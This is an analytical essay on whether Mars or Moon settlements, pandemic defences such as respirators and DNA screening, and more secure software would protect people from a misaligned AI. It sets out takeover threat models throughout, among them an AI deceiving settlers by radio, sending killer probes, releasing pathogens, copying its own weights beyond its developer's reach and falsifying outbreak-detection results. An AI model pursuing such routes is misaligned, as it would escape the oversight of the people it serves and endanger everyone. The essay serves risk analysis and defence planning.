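Suppose Musk is right anyway, and a city on Mars could support itself in twenty years. If the yearly chance of AGI is 20 percent for ten years and 2 percent after that, as in one of the earlier examples, there is about a 9 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. Even a successful international effort to delay superintelligence until 2040 would end several years before the city could support itself.

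### What does distance protect against?

Distance protects best against disasters that stay where they start. The philosopher Ian Stoner argues that a Mars colony would protect against only a narrow range of threats, because people would carry war and environmental destruction with them. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, replies that people on Mars could start a nuclear war, but a nuclear war on Earth need not spread there. Practical Ethics adds that a long voyage acts as a natural quarantine against disease.

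If two self-sufficient worlds each have an independent 1 percent chance of destroying themselves in a given century, the chance that both do so in that century is one in ten thousand. A settlement that still needs Earth can also help, as long as it can outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter and then send people back.

Neither point helps much with a misaligned AI. An AI does not burn out like an epidemic, so Earth might never become safe to return to. The risks to different planets are not independent either. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Toby Ord as writing that a few risks, including misaligned AGI, are "almost completely correlated" across planets, so if they affect one, they will probably affect all. Even the Practical Ethics post, which defends Musk, accepts that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone,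 but says that spreading out would give people more time to respond.

To be safe from a misaligned AI on Earth, settlers would want four things to be true.

They must be able to live without supplies from Earth when the catastrophe happens.

People in space would survive only if the AI couldn't reach them. It could try to break into a settlement's computers by radio, or use radio to deceive the people listening. It could also send an automated killer probe, which a commenter on Rendall's essay points out is far easier to send than a human colony. Another commenter notes that present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. A probe that reached Mars would have an easy target, since people there would depend on sealed walls and working pumps.

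People in space would survive only if the AI had no reason to go there, and distance alone doesn't remove the usual reasons. Other worlds contain resources too, and settlers who could build a rival AI would be a threat wherever they lived. The same commenter asks why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. Most answers, such as the AI wanting to turn everything available into computers, would also apply to a colony on Pluto.

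Finally, the settlers would also have to avoid building a misaligned AI themselves. They would be under unusual pressure to build AI, because a new settlement has far more work than its people can do.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Say the settlement has a 10 percent chance of being self-sufficient in time. If so, it has a 20 percent chance of being out of the AI's reach, a 30 percent chance that the AI has no reason to come, and a 50 percent chance that the settlers build no dangerous AI of their own. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is

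0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent.

That is too strict, though, because the settlers would be safe from an AI that either couldn't reach Mars or had no reason to go there. The chance that at least one of these protections holds is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44 percent, which raises the settlement's overall chance to 0.1 × 0.44 × 0.5, or 2.2 percent. If an AI ambitious enough to want Mars would also be good at building spacecraft, 44 percent is too high. Multiplying 2.2 percent by a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe gives about one chance in 450 that the settlement keeps humanity going when it would otherwise have died out, though the eight billion people on Earth would still be dead or under the AI's control.

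### Thorstad's argument and Rendall's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad reached a pessimistic view of space settlement while arguing about something broader, whether preventing extinction is overwhelmingly more important than other good causes. Harris summarises his paper, *High risk, low reward*. It starts from a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction, r. Measured in centuries, the expected value of the future is then

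(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would make it worth five. If the risk is 2 percent a century, the future is worth 49 centuries, and removing this century's risk would make it worth 50. The gain is one century in both cases, which is valuable but not astronomically so.

Reducing this century's risk is worth more if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls and stays low. Suppose that the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. The future is then worth 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds another 200. One reason people give for expecting such a fall is that humanity will spread to other planets. Thorstad accepts that this would reduce some risks but thinks it is unlikely to help against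 the most worrying ones, including bioterrorism and misaligned AI.

He seems too pessimistic about bioterrorism, since somebody would have to carry the pathogen to each settlement. His conclusion about AI is more plausible, but the paper offers little support for it. A commenter on Harris's summary complains that AGI gets only a footnote, and Rendall notes that Thorstad explicitly sets AGI's effects aside.

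Rendall replies that a radio message works only if somebody receives it. Some groups would settle other worlds to get away from Earth, for religious or moral reasons or to preserve humanity, and they might refuse all contact. Some messages would still get past their controls, as foreign radio broadcasts did in totalitarian states, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking them. But if there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to succeed in staying isolated. He suggests that with about ten in the solar system, there is a reasonable chance that some would ban contact and enforce the ban.

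This addresses the threat by radio but not the killer probe. Rendall thinks an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that settlers who saw an attack coming across a huge distance would have the advantage. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the usual reasons for fearing a misaligned AI. An AI with a reason to take over Earth probably has some reason to want the rest of the solar system, even if it doesn't hurry. The second claim depends on settlers matching the weapons of an AI that has all of Earth's industry.

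It would also be hard for a settlement to be both isolated and strong. Rendall suggests that some settlers could protect themselves with a superintelligence of their own, but that only helps if they have solved alignment, in which case Earth could use the solution too. Others, he suggests, might give up modern technology, but he admits that they could not then detect an attack. They would also need a planet with breathable air, which rules out Mars and the Moon, and the nearest possible one is in another star system. One commenter says that interstellar settlement would be so difficult that a world with high risk would be unlikely to survive long enough to achieve it.

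### Refuges on Earth

Refuges on Earth, such as bunkers, submarines and remote islands stocked with food, could keep some people alive through many disasters, and Practical Ethics points out that building them would cost little compared with settling Mars. Stoner jokes that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs "because they lacked blankets" rather than a space programme. Gottlieb thinks it is fairer to compare a space programme with a huge series of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, which makes the choice harder.

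A commenter on the Practical Ethics post says that even after a nuclear war and a pandemic, Earth would be far more habitable than Mars, because it would still have breathable air, liquid water and soil. The commenter adds that anyone able to kill everybody on Earth, including people in bunkers and submarines, could easily send a few warheads to Mars as well.

Refuges on Earth would help most against a misaligned AI that kills most people and then fails, perhaps because nobody is left to run the power stations it needs. The survivors could wait, come out and rebuild. A superintelligence with its own robots and power supply would not fail in this way. Stored food would then only delay the survivors' deaths, and a bunker would be much closer than Mars to the AI's mines and factories. But people could build bunkers within a few years, so bunkers at least have some chance of being ready in time.

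Gottlieb replies that distance could protect against a wider range of disasters than most measures on Earth, whose effectiveness other researchers have questioned. Gottlieb also argues that even if Mars is a poor refuge, its ice could supply rocket fuel for journeys to better ones. Those journeys would come even later than a city on Mars.

The Practical Ethics post notes a more practical benefit, which is that engineers who learn to recycle air and grow food in a sealed habitat could use the same methods on Earth. It also suggests that it may be easier to interest people in building such habitats for space. A funder who cares only about survival could test the habitats in a desert without paying for rockets.

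### New dangers from going into space

Settling more worlds makes humanity safer from disasters that stay on one world but increases the risk from disasters that spread between them. Another commenter on Rendall's essay worries that each new settlement adds to the danger if any settlement can build something that destroys all the others. If each inhabited world has an independent 1 percent chance per century of doing so, humanity's risk per century rises from 1 percent with one world to about 9.6 percent with ten.

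Governments would struggle to enforce limits on AI in space settlements. An inspector would need six to nine months to reach Mars, and the settlers would know someone was coming. The isolated settlements that Rendall hopes for would be the hardest to check, since people who refuse all contact with Earth will also refuse inspectors.

Computers in orbit are the nearer problem. SpaceX wants to launch satellites, potentially millions of them, that run AI on solar power, and expects to start as early as 2028. In July Musk gave a date of 2027, according to TMTPost. Satellites would get nearly constant sunlight and avoid the wait for a grid connection that now limits data centres on Earth. If the plan works, AI developers will have more computing power sooner, leaving less time to put every slower protection in place.

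Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so computers in orbit would still be subject to national law. A government could also refuse to license launches, starting with those of SpaceX, which has carried more than 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. Computers would be harder to control after launch. Officials can enter a data centre on the ground or cut off its power, but if a misaligned AI took over computers in orbit, people might have to shoot down thousands of satellites to stop it.

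The Moon plan could weaken the refuge it creates in a similar way. Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* describes a project that would put heavy industry beside the future city. SpaceX also intends to build an electromagnetic launcher there to send cargo into space without rockets, and says that a lunar presence would allow AI computing to grow by terawatts a year. A misaligned AI would need factories, power and transport to reach people in space, and all three might already be operating on the Moon.

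A spacefaring society may also learn to move asteroids. This could prevent a collision with Earth, but anyone who can push an asteroid away from a planet could in principle push one towards it. Practical Ethics lists methods for nudging asteroid orbits among dangers that did not exist a century ago. It estimates that all natural threats together carry a risk of at most about one in a million a year, so even a tiny yearly chance of a deliberate impact could outweigh the protection. A misaligned AI that controlled the spacecraft could also cause such an impact.

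The political scientist Daniel Deudney fears war between worlds and, in a passage quoted by Rendall, compares the settled solar system to the islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". He says powerful lasers and energy beams might cross the inner solar system as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth, though he accepts that greater distances would eventually prevent attacks that fast. Rendall thinks distance would also remove many reasons to fight. He writes that Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. A commenter cites an estimate that lasers work against a target that can react only within about one light-second, slightly less than the distance to the Moon. Mars is never closer to Earth than about three light-minutes.

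Rendall's argument is strongest for distant worlds whose people trade little and want nothing from each other. Early settlements will instead depend on Earth for supplies, and governments or companies on Earth will own much of what is there. These conditions make disputes more likely, and they would last for decades before the settlements could serve as refuges.

SpaceX, which promises humanity a refuge in space, has also been building frontier AI since February 2026, when it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models. People who invest in SpaceX to speed up work on the refuge are therefore also paying to speed up AI, which might make the refuge necessary. According to SpaceX's accounts, which include xAI for the whole of 2025, capital spending that year was $12.7 billion on AI and $3.8 billion on space. The space division also spent $3 billion on Starship research, which narrows the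 gap, although the AI division had research costs of its own. In the first three months of 2026, capital spending was $7.7 billion on AI, more than seven times the $1.05 billion spent on space.

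## Do defences against pandemics also protect against AI?

People could have better respirators, air filters and vaccines long before anyone could live on Mars without help from Earth. These defences would help against natural epidemics even if no AI ever attacked anyone. Whether they would also protect against a misaligned AI depends on how it attacked.

Pathogens appear in many AI takeover scenarios because an attacker could use one with little physical help. A pathogen replicates and spreads from person to person, so a small amount could in principle reach billions of people. It also leaves intact the power stations, factories and data centres that an AI would need and a nuclear war would destroy. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AI kills most of humanity with engineered diseases that spread before anyone notices them. By then it has robots to do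 the physical work. An AI without robots would still need people to run the power grid, so it would have less reason to kill everyone. But it could threaten a pandemic, or start one to weaken governments that might shut it down.

Most research on AI and biological weapons is about people misusing AI to make them, rather than a misaligned AI making them itself. Some people are already trying. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) writes that Anthropic has revealed five attempts to get Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins, all by people who hid which country they were in. AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests and close the accounts of people who make them. Neither measure does much against a misaligned AI, which may be the same model that was meant to refuse. But a misaligned AI would need much the same materials and laboratory work as a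 human attacker, and its pathogen would have to infect people in the same ways. Defences at those stages could therefore work against both.

### What can AI already do in biology?

AI models do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that the leading model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on it, even in their own specialities. In the paper's experiment, novices had up to 13 hours to work on biology tasks that need only a computer, with help from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The novices beat the expert scores on several tests. The models often did even better on their own, so experiments on how much AI helps people may understate what an AI could do by itself.

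Results in the laboratory have been much less impressive. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 percent of the novices with LLMs finished all three, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. That is about four people compared with five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the median virologist had predicted 40 percent with LLMs and 30 percent with only the internet.

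The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), acknowledges that participants did separate steps and never had to combine them into a whole process, which would be harder. But the trial used models from the summer of 2025, and later ones are much more capable.

AI can also design biological parts that do not exist in nature. In August 2026 Stanford researchers announced that they had used AI to create new viruses that kill the bacterium *E. coli*, which could be useful in medicine. Guerra writes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that AI cannot yet design viruses that infect humans, and that even the viruses that infect bacteria required elite scientists, excellent equipment and hundreds of attempts. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) also describes the huge amount of manual laboratory work as a barrier to making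 weapons. This work would slow a misaligned AI too, unless it could recruit people or use machines to do it.

### How large is the risk?

The largest survey of expert opinion on this is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI gained certain abilities or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

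The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the estimate was 1.25 percent, or 0.4 percent with safeguards. The safeguards were measures by AI companies against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Over ten years at these rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12 percent without the safeguards and 4 percent with them.

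Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied a risk of 1.5 percent. But when Parry and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters, many of them experts, about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median answer was again 0.3 percent. It fell to 0.2 percent among those who answered again after seeing the Active Site results. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but the comparison suggests that when the AI milestone arrives, people may not raise their forecasts as much as they said they would. The middle half of the later forecasts ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent.

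History gives some support for a low figure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Very few people who could make a biological weapon seem to want to. This record is much less informative about a misaligned AI, because nobody knows how often such an AI would want to make one.

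The survey also counts epidemics far too small to threaten civilisation. In August 2026 RAND, a policy research organisation, published a plan to prevent epidemics about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or larger. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes nine overlapping measures. They restrict access to dangerous information and materials, look for signs of misuse, and deter attackers. One idea is to pool warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, since each may see only noise in its own data.

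RAND sorted attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state that nearly matches the United States in AI and biology. Governments can often stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials. This mostly doesn't work against a state programme, but governments can deter one. A misaligned AI could be hard to stop or deter, because it might have the skills of a state programme but no country to punish.

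Guerra, the report's lead author, describes another form of deterrence that might still work on an AI. An attacker may abandon an attack if it expects a rapid response to defeat it. An AI that expected people to shut it down after a failed attack would have the same reason to hold back, at least until it was stronger.

The hardest measures in RAND's plan would take more than four years to build. On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive before those were finished. Several of the plan's measures would also be weaker if the United States acted alone.

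### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Those that screen orders check that the customer is a legitimate researcher and compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked on cryptographic methods for screening, estimates in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access to dangerous DNA more than a hundredfold.

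Screening is not universal yet. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the US rules do not bind the whole private market. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed mandatory screening in June 2026, and members of Congress have proposed a law. Guerra wants the same rules to apply to machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

Screening against a list can miss new designs. Researchers have already used open-source protein-design software to produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening tools did not reliably catch. They helped patch the gap, but CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once new organisms are fairly easy to design. Suppliers would then need software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does.

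### Detecting an outbreak early

Unlike an ordinary medical test, which looks for one disease, metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or air. A computer can then look for sequences that keep becoming more common. Esvelt argues that this can reliably detect anything that spreads exponentially, because a pathogen leaves more copies of its genes as it infects more people. Sequencing could therefore catch a disease that causes no symptoms at first. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s.

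*The four pillars*, a plan by the biosecurity grantmaker Andrew Snyder-Beattie, aims to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it. If infections double every three days, they multiply about a thousandfold in a month. So the system would have to recognise the pathogen by the time about 0.1 percent of people, or eight million worldwide, had been infected.

Snyder-Beattie thinks that initial programmes could do this by the end of 2027 for less than $100 million a year. Esvelt's nonprofit SecureBio has published studies on sampling sewage and indoor air, and other early projects are under way. But the Belfer Center still calls American outbreak detection too reactive, so a reliable worldwide system by the end of 2027 looks unlikely.

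An early alarm does not protect anyone unless people have something to do when they hear it.

### Why physical barriers have an advantage

A vaccine teaches the immune system to recognise a particular pathogen, and a drug usually attacks a particular part of one. Developers have to identify the threat before they can design either, and then test, make and distribute it. An attacker can change the pathogen so that existing medicines no longer work, as Soviet scientists did when they engineered plague to resist more than fifteen antibiotics. An attacker can also release several pathogens at once.

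Esvelt argues that defenders can avoid this contest by stopping pathogens before they enter the body. A filter catches particles even if they carry a virus nobody has seen before. Snyder-Beattie builds most of his plan on the same point. An attacker could invent many pathogens, but every one that harms people directly must physically get into them. The lungs are the weakest point, because people can boil water and wash their hands but cannot stop breathing.

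*The four pillars* compares five kinds of breathing protection:

| Protection | Reduction in particles inhaled | Price of one |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | less than 10-fold | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10- to 100-fold | $0.50–$1 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100- to more than 1,000-fold | $20–$80 |
| Powered respirator | about 10,000-fold | $600–$2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | about 1 million-fold | $2,000–$10,000 |

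Snyder-Beattie favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask that covers the nose and mouth. It can work for six months without new filters and last more than ten years in storage. Studies he cites suggest that protecting 12 to 45 million American workers would probably keep power, water, food and hospitals going while everyone else stayed at home. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. His more ambitious target is 30 million for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for less than $5.

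Respirators work far better if everyone wears one that also filters the air they breathe out. Esvelt estimates, very roughly, that somebody who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units. A respirator that stops 99 percent would let through 100 of them. If the patient wears one too, only one unit gets through. That is still only marginal protection against a disease as contagious as measles, and it assumes that both people wear their masks properly. Esvelt therefore wants comfortable powered respirators that work even when the wearer lifts the mask to adjust it.

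People also have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they need rooms with clean air. Filters can provide it, but Esvelt notes that pushing enough air through them is expensive and often noisy. He has higher hopes for far-ultraviolet light (wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres), which kills viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces. Protein absorbs this light so strongly that it does not get through the outermost layer of the skin or eyes.

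A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules of ultraviolet light per square centimetre kills about 90 percent of pathogens. One standards body allows 478 millijoules a day on the skin, enough for that dose every minute or two over an eight-hour day. Another allows only 23, enough for one dose every 20 to 40 minutes. Even the higher limit is too low to protect two people talking face to face, since the air between them may need a millijoule every second. Esvelt suggests lamps that brighten only when somebody speaks or coughs, but these would need better light-emitting diodes and more safety research.

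In 2022, krypton chloride lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker in an office with ten square metres for each. Esvelt puts American losses from common infections at about $2,000 per worker a year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of those losses to pay for themselves. That would be difficult, because people also catch diseases at home and on the bus. As of 2022, nobody had tested whether the lamps reduced infections in human populations. Cheaper lamps would make this the easiest defence to spread, since employers would buy them to prevent colds and flu.

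Snyder-Beattie also wants to know whether ordinary people could make a building safe in two weeks, for instance by turning household insulation into air filters. He would spend $5 million to $10 million a year to find out. The approach may not work at all, but testing it would be cheap.

### What rapid vaccines can add

Physical barriers would give people time to develop vaccines or drugs, which they would eventually need if the pathogen did not die out. Several governments and charities want to have a working, approved vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new disease. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that this would be much too slow against a deliberate attack. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. If an attacker released a pathogen in many places, it would start out more widespread than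 omicron did.

AI may well shorten the design stage to hours, but trials and manufacturing would still take up most of the 100 days. Fast responses to natural outbreaks are useful practice. Guerra gives the example of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which recently funded fast vaccine development against Ebola in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. She adds that such responses deter attackers only if attackers can see them work.

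### What if the attacker had studied the defences?

A misaligned AI could read everything published about biodefence, and might also obtain the screening software. This would help it most against defences that work by recognising a threat. It could look for a design that the software would miss, and it would have no reason to pick a disease for which governments had stockpiled a vaccine.

Physical barriers would lose much less of their value, because knowing how a filter works does not help anyone design a virus that can get through it. An AI would have to get around them, for example by releasing a pathogen that spread undetected while the respirators were still in warehouses. Air filters and germicidal lamps that are always on would help even then, because they work whether or not anyone knows there is an outbreak.

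Sequencing would help with quiet outbreaks, and Snyder-Beattie argues that it should favour the defender in the long run. An AI good enough to redesign pathogens should also be good enough to spot them, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right if the defenders have an AI they can trust. If the best available AI is the attacker, they may be relying on it to detect its own pathogens. A simpler program that tracks which sequences are becoming more common would be safer, though an AI that had broken into the program's computers could still falsify the results. Powered respirators and smart ventilation systems could have the same weakness, but elastomeric respirators have no software to attack.

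The AI could also attack something other than human lungs. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* considers threats to agriculture much less worrying than threats to human bodies, but does not rule them out. An AI might also not use biology at all. It is a larger question whether any set of defences can hold against a superintelligence with many other options.

Besides saving their wearers, respirators could make takeover harder for a less capable AI that needs society to collapse first. If power engineers, police and soldiers can keep working through an epidemic, people can still find the AI's computers and turn them off. This benefit comes from protecting essential workers, who make up perhaps a tenth of the population by Esvelt's estimate.

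Most people don't have this protection yet, but they could soon. In October, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) wrote in *Biosecurity Strategy* that current defences were inadequate and that the teams to build better ones did not exist.

### Biology that adds to the danger

Making a respirator better does not teach anyone to make a worse virus. Much of the rest of biology is dual use.

Design tools are the clearest case of a technology that would be useful to both drug developers and attackers. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes software that can design new proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism. Guerra worries most about open-source tools and public data, especially data that links a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how deadly it is. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, she proposes that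 scientists keep producing such data but that only legitimate researchers get access to the most dangerous sets. Such restrictions would slow some useful research, including on vaccines.

Automated laboratories may help a misaligned AI even more than they help a human attacker. They use robots to carry out experiments that a customer or an AI specifies, and they could make medical research much faster. But manual work is one of the main barriers to turning a design into a real pathogen. A human attacker can try to learn that work, whereas an AI has no hands. If automated laboratories were widespread, an AI could use their robots instead. The laboratories' owners could reduce the danger by checking each experiment and requiring a person to approve risky ones, though this would cause some delay. These laboratories are therefore a poor choice for a funder who wants to speed up only protective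 technologies, unless the money goes to the checks.

Some research deliberately makes pathogens more dangerous to learn how they might evolve. Other projects look for animal viruses that could cause a pandemic. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew of a credible candidate, but that one agency hoped to find many and publish their genomes in a list ranked by threat. He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people had the skills to assemble the simplest viruses from published instructions, so such a list could make any of those people a danger to the world. He proposed a treaty against this kind of testing, and wanted laboratories to be liable for catastrophes and to carry insurance. Stopping this work would do little harm to physical defences such as filters, because their makers do not need to know which virus is most dangerous.

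Accidental releases would remain a danger even if everybody had good intentions. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) calls them a serious vulnerability already, at a time when AI is expanding what biologists can do. If AI led to ten times as many risky experiments, each as safe as before, we should expect ten times as many accidental releases.

Mirror life is the most extreme case. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right glove. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not fight a mirror bacterium properly. Snyder-Beattie describes a worst case in which one organism infects people, animals and plants, survives in soil and dust, and spreads worldwide within months.

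Mirror life would also weaken several of the defences above. Ordinary sequencing relies on natural enzymes, which cannot read mirror-image DNA, so detection would need other methods. A respirator that stops 99 percent of particles might not be enough outdoors, because contaminated soil could keep exposing people. Indoor air would need constant cleaning. Shulman, in *Envisioning a world immune*, guesses that some rich countries could live under the safety conditions of the strictest laboratories if they had years of warning and mobilised as they did in the Second World War.

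Mirror bacteria should be easier to give up than most dangerous technologies, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, including possible drugs, without building a living cell. Bans tend to hold when hardly anyone wants what they forbid, as Sandberg found with human cloning.

### Would AI make biology more dangerous before it made it safer?

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that humanity should hurry to build an aligned superintelligence to protect everyone from engineered plagues. This is a version of Bostrom's argument for early superintelligence. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues against it.

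The essay accepts that an aligned superintelligence could end the danger, but warns about the years before one exists. AI companies can try to stop their models from helping attackers, but jailbreaks exist and some competitor will probably be careless. More importantly, the essay argues, AI speeds up biology in general, and nobody can advance a whole science without learning the dangerous parts too. If humanity would have learned how to make an extinction-level pathogen within a hundred years without AI, and AI makes a century of progress possible in a decade, somebody could make one by 2036, and governments would have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred.

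It also describes a trade-off. The period of extra biological risk is shortest if AI goes very quickly from helping scientists to being powerful enough to stop every attack, but a transition that fast would leave hardly any time to align the AI.

One commenter on the essay doubts that people are ignorant enough for the argument to work, and guesses that a state could have built a world-ending pathogen decades ago for about $100 million. If so, the danger depends more on who gains access than on scientific progress. Another objects that AI could speed up the management of biology as well as biology itself. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them, and AI companies could give defenders a similar lead in biology. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for at least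 as much attention to AI's defensive uses as to its threats.

The comparison with software is weaker than it looks because a company can send a security patch to millions of computers overnight, but people need weeks or months to make a vaccine and give it to everyone. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises an earlier RAND analysis that found biology currently favours the attacker. The defenders' one advantage was better access to money, equipment and knowledge, and AI may erode it. Scharfman and Strahle add that AI improves much faster than anyone can build physical defences.

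Their point supports the essay's claim about timing without showing that AI must make biology more dangerous overall.

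## Does more secure software leave a misaligned AI less to attack?

Software ought to be easier to defend than the human body, because people can redesign it as well as patch it quickly.

A misaligned AI that wanted to escape its developer's control would need computers to run on, money, and access to physical systems such as power grids and automated laboratories. It could get all of these by breaking into other people's computers. If it couldn't break in, it would have to earn them or persuade people to hand them over, which would usually be slower and easier to notice.

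Secure software would also help prevent a powerful model's weights from being copied off its developer's computers. A thief who copied them could run the model on any suitable computers, remove its safety training and ignore the rules that its developer had to follow. The developer would lose some of its lead, and so some of the time it might have spent on safety. A misaligned model could even copy its own weights to computers that its developer couldn't switch off.

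People already use AI to break into computer systems. According to SC Media, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that suspected Chinese state-backed attackers had used its programming tool Claude Code in a campaign against about 30 organisations.

### What encryption and signatures guarantee

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the right key, a long secret number. In shared-key encryption, the sender and the recipient use the same key. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. Senders usually combine the two by encrypting a file with a shared key and then encrypting that key with the recipient's public key (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

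To create a digital signature, the sender signs a message with a private key, and the recipient checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Browsers check signatures to make sure they have reached a bank's real website, and phones check them before installing an update.

These guarantees hold only if nobody can do certain calculations fast enough. A 128-bit shared key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. RSA, a public-key method from the 1970s, relies on it being hard to work out which two large prime numbers somebody multiplied together. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and cryptographers trust a method because many clever people have tried and failed to break it.

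A signature also can't show that the signer is honest, and encryption doesn't help once an attacker controls the computer where someone reads the message. Attackers therefore usually look for mistakes in the surrounding software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that even the flaws Claude first found in cryptographic libraries were programming errors rather than flaws in the mathematics.

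### What a proof about a program shows

Programmers normally look for mistakes by running a program on examples, which shows only that it works on those examples. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, and the proof can cover every possible input.

Suppose a bank's program moves x pounds from Ann's account, which holds a pounds, to Bob's, which holds b. Afterwards Ann has a − x and Bob has b + x. The bank wants a proof that no balance ever falls below zero, so the programmer makes the program refuse any transfer in which x is greater than a. Ann's balance then can't fall below zero, because if x ≤ a then a − x ≥ 0. But the proof fails for Bob, because x can be negative. If Bob has £20 and Ann "sends" him −£50, he ends up with −£30 and she gains £50. Tests that used only positive amounts would have missed this.

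The programmer could make the program also refuse any transfer that would leave Bob below zero. The proof would then succeed, but if Bob had £80, Ann could still take £50 from him. The proof would be valid, but the bank would have proved the wrong statement. It should have required that a transfer never lowers the recipient's balance.

The proof could also fail to match the machine. It treats balances as ordinary whole numbers, but a computer that stores each balance in 32 bits may not be able to hold a number above 2,147,483,647. Adding one pound to a balance of that size can turn the balance into a large negative number. A better proof would include this limit, but no proof can include everything about a real chip, which may overheat or contain a design error.

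Real projects prove similar statements. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that any transaction a blockchain accepts will be able to pay its fees when the network carries it out. The proof was about a model of the system and took four person-weeks in July 2025.

Proving the wrong statement is a practical problem too. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October, the formal statement did not match the paper's theorem in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13 percent), according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Keles, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), is optimistic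 about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been verified, because people mean such different things by "verified".

A proof about software doesn't prevent mistakes by the people who use it either. Most data breaches come from human error, according to IBM figures cited in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). An AI that can persuade an administrator to give it a password can get in without finding a bug in the software.

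### How AI made proofs cheaper

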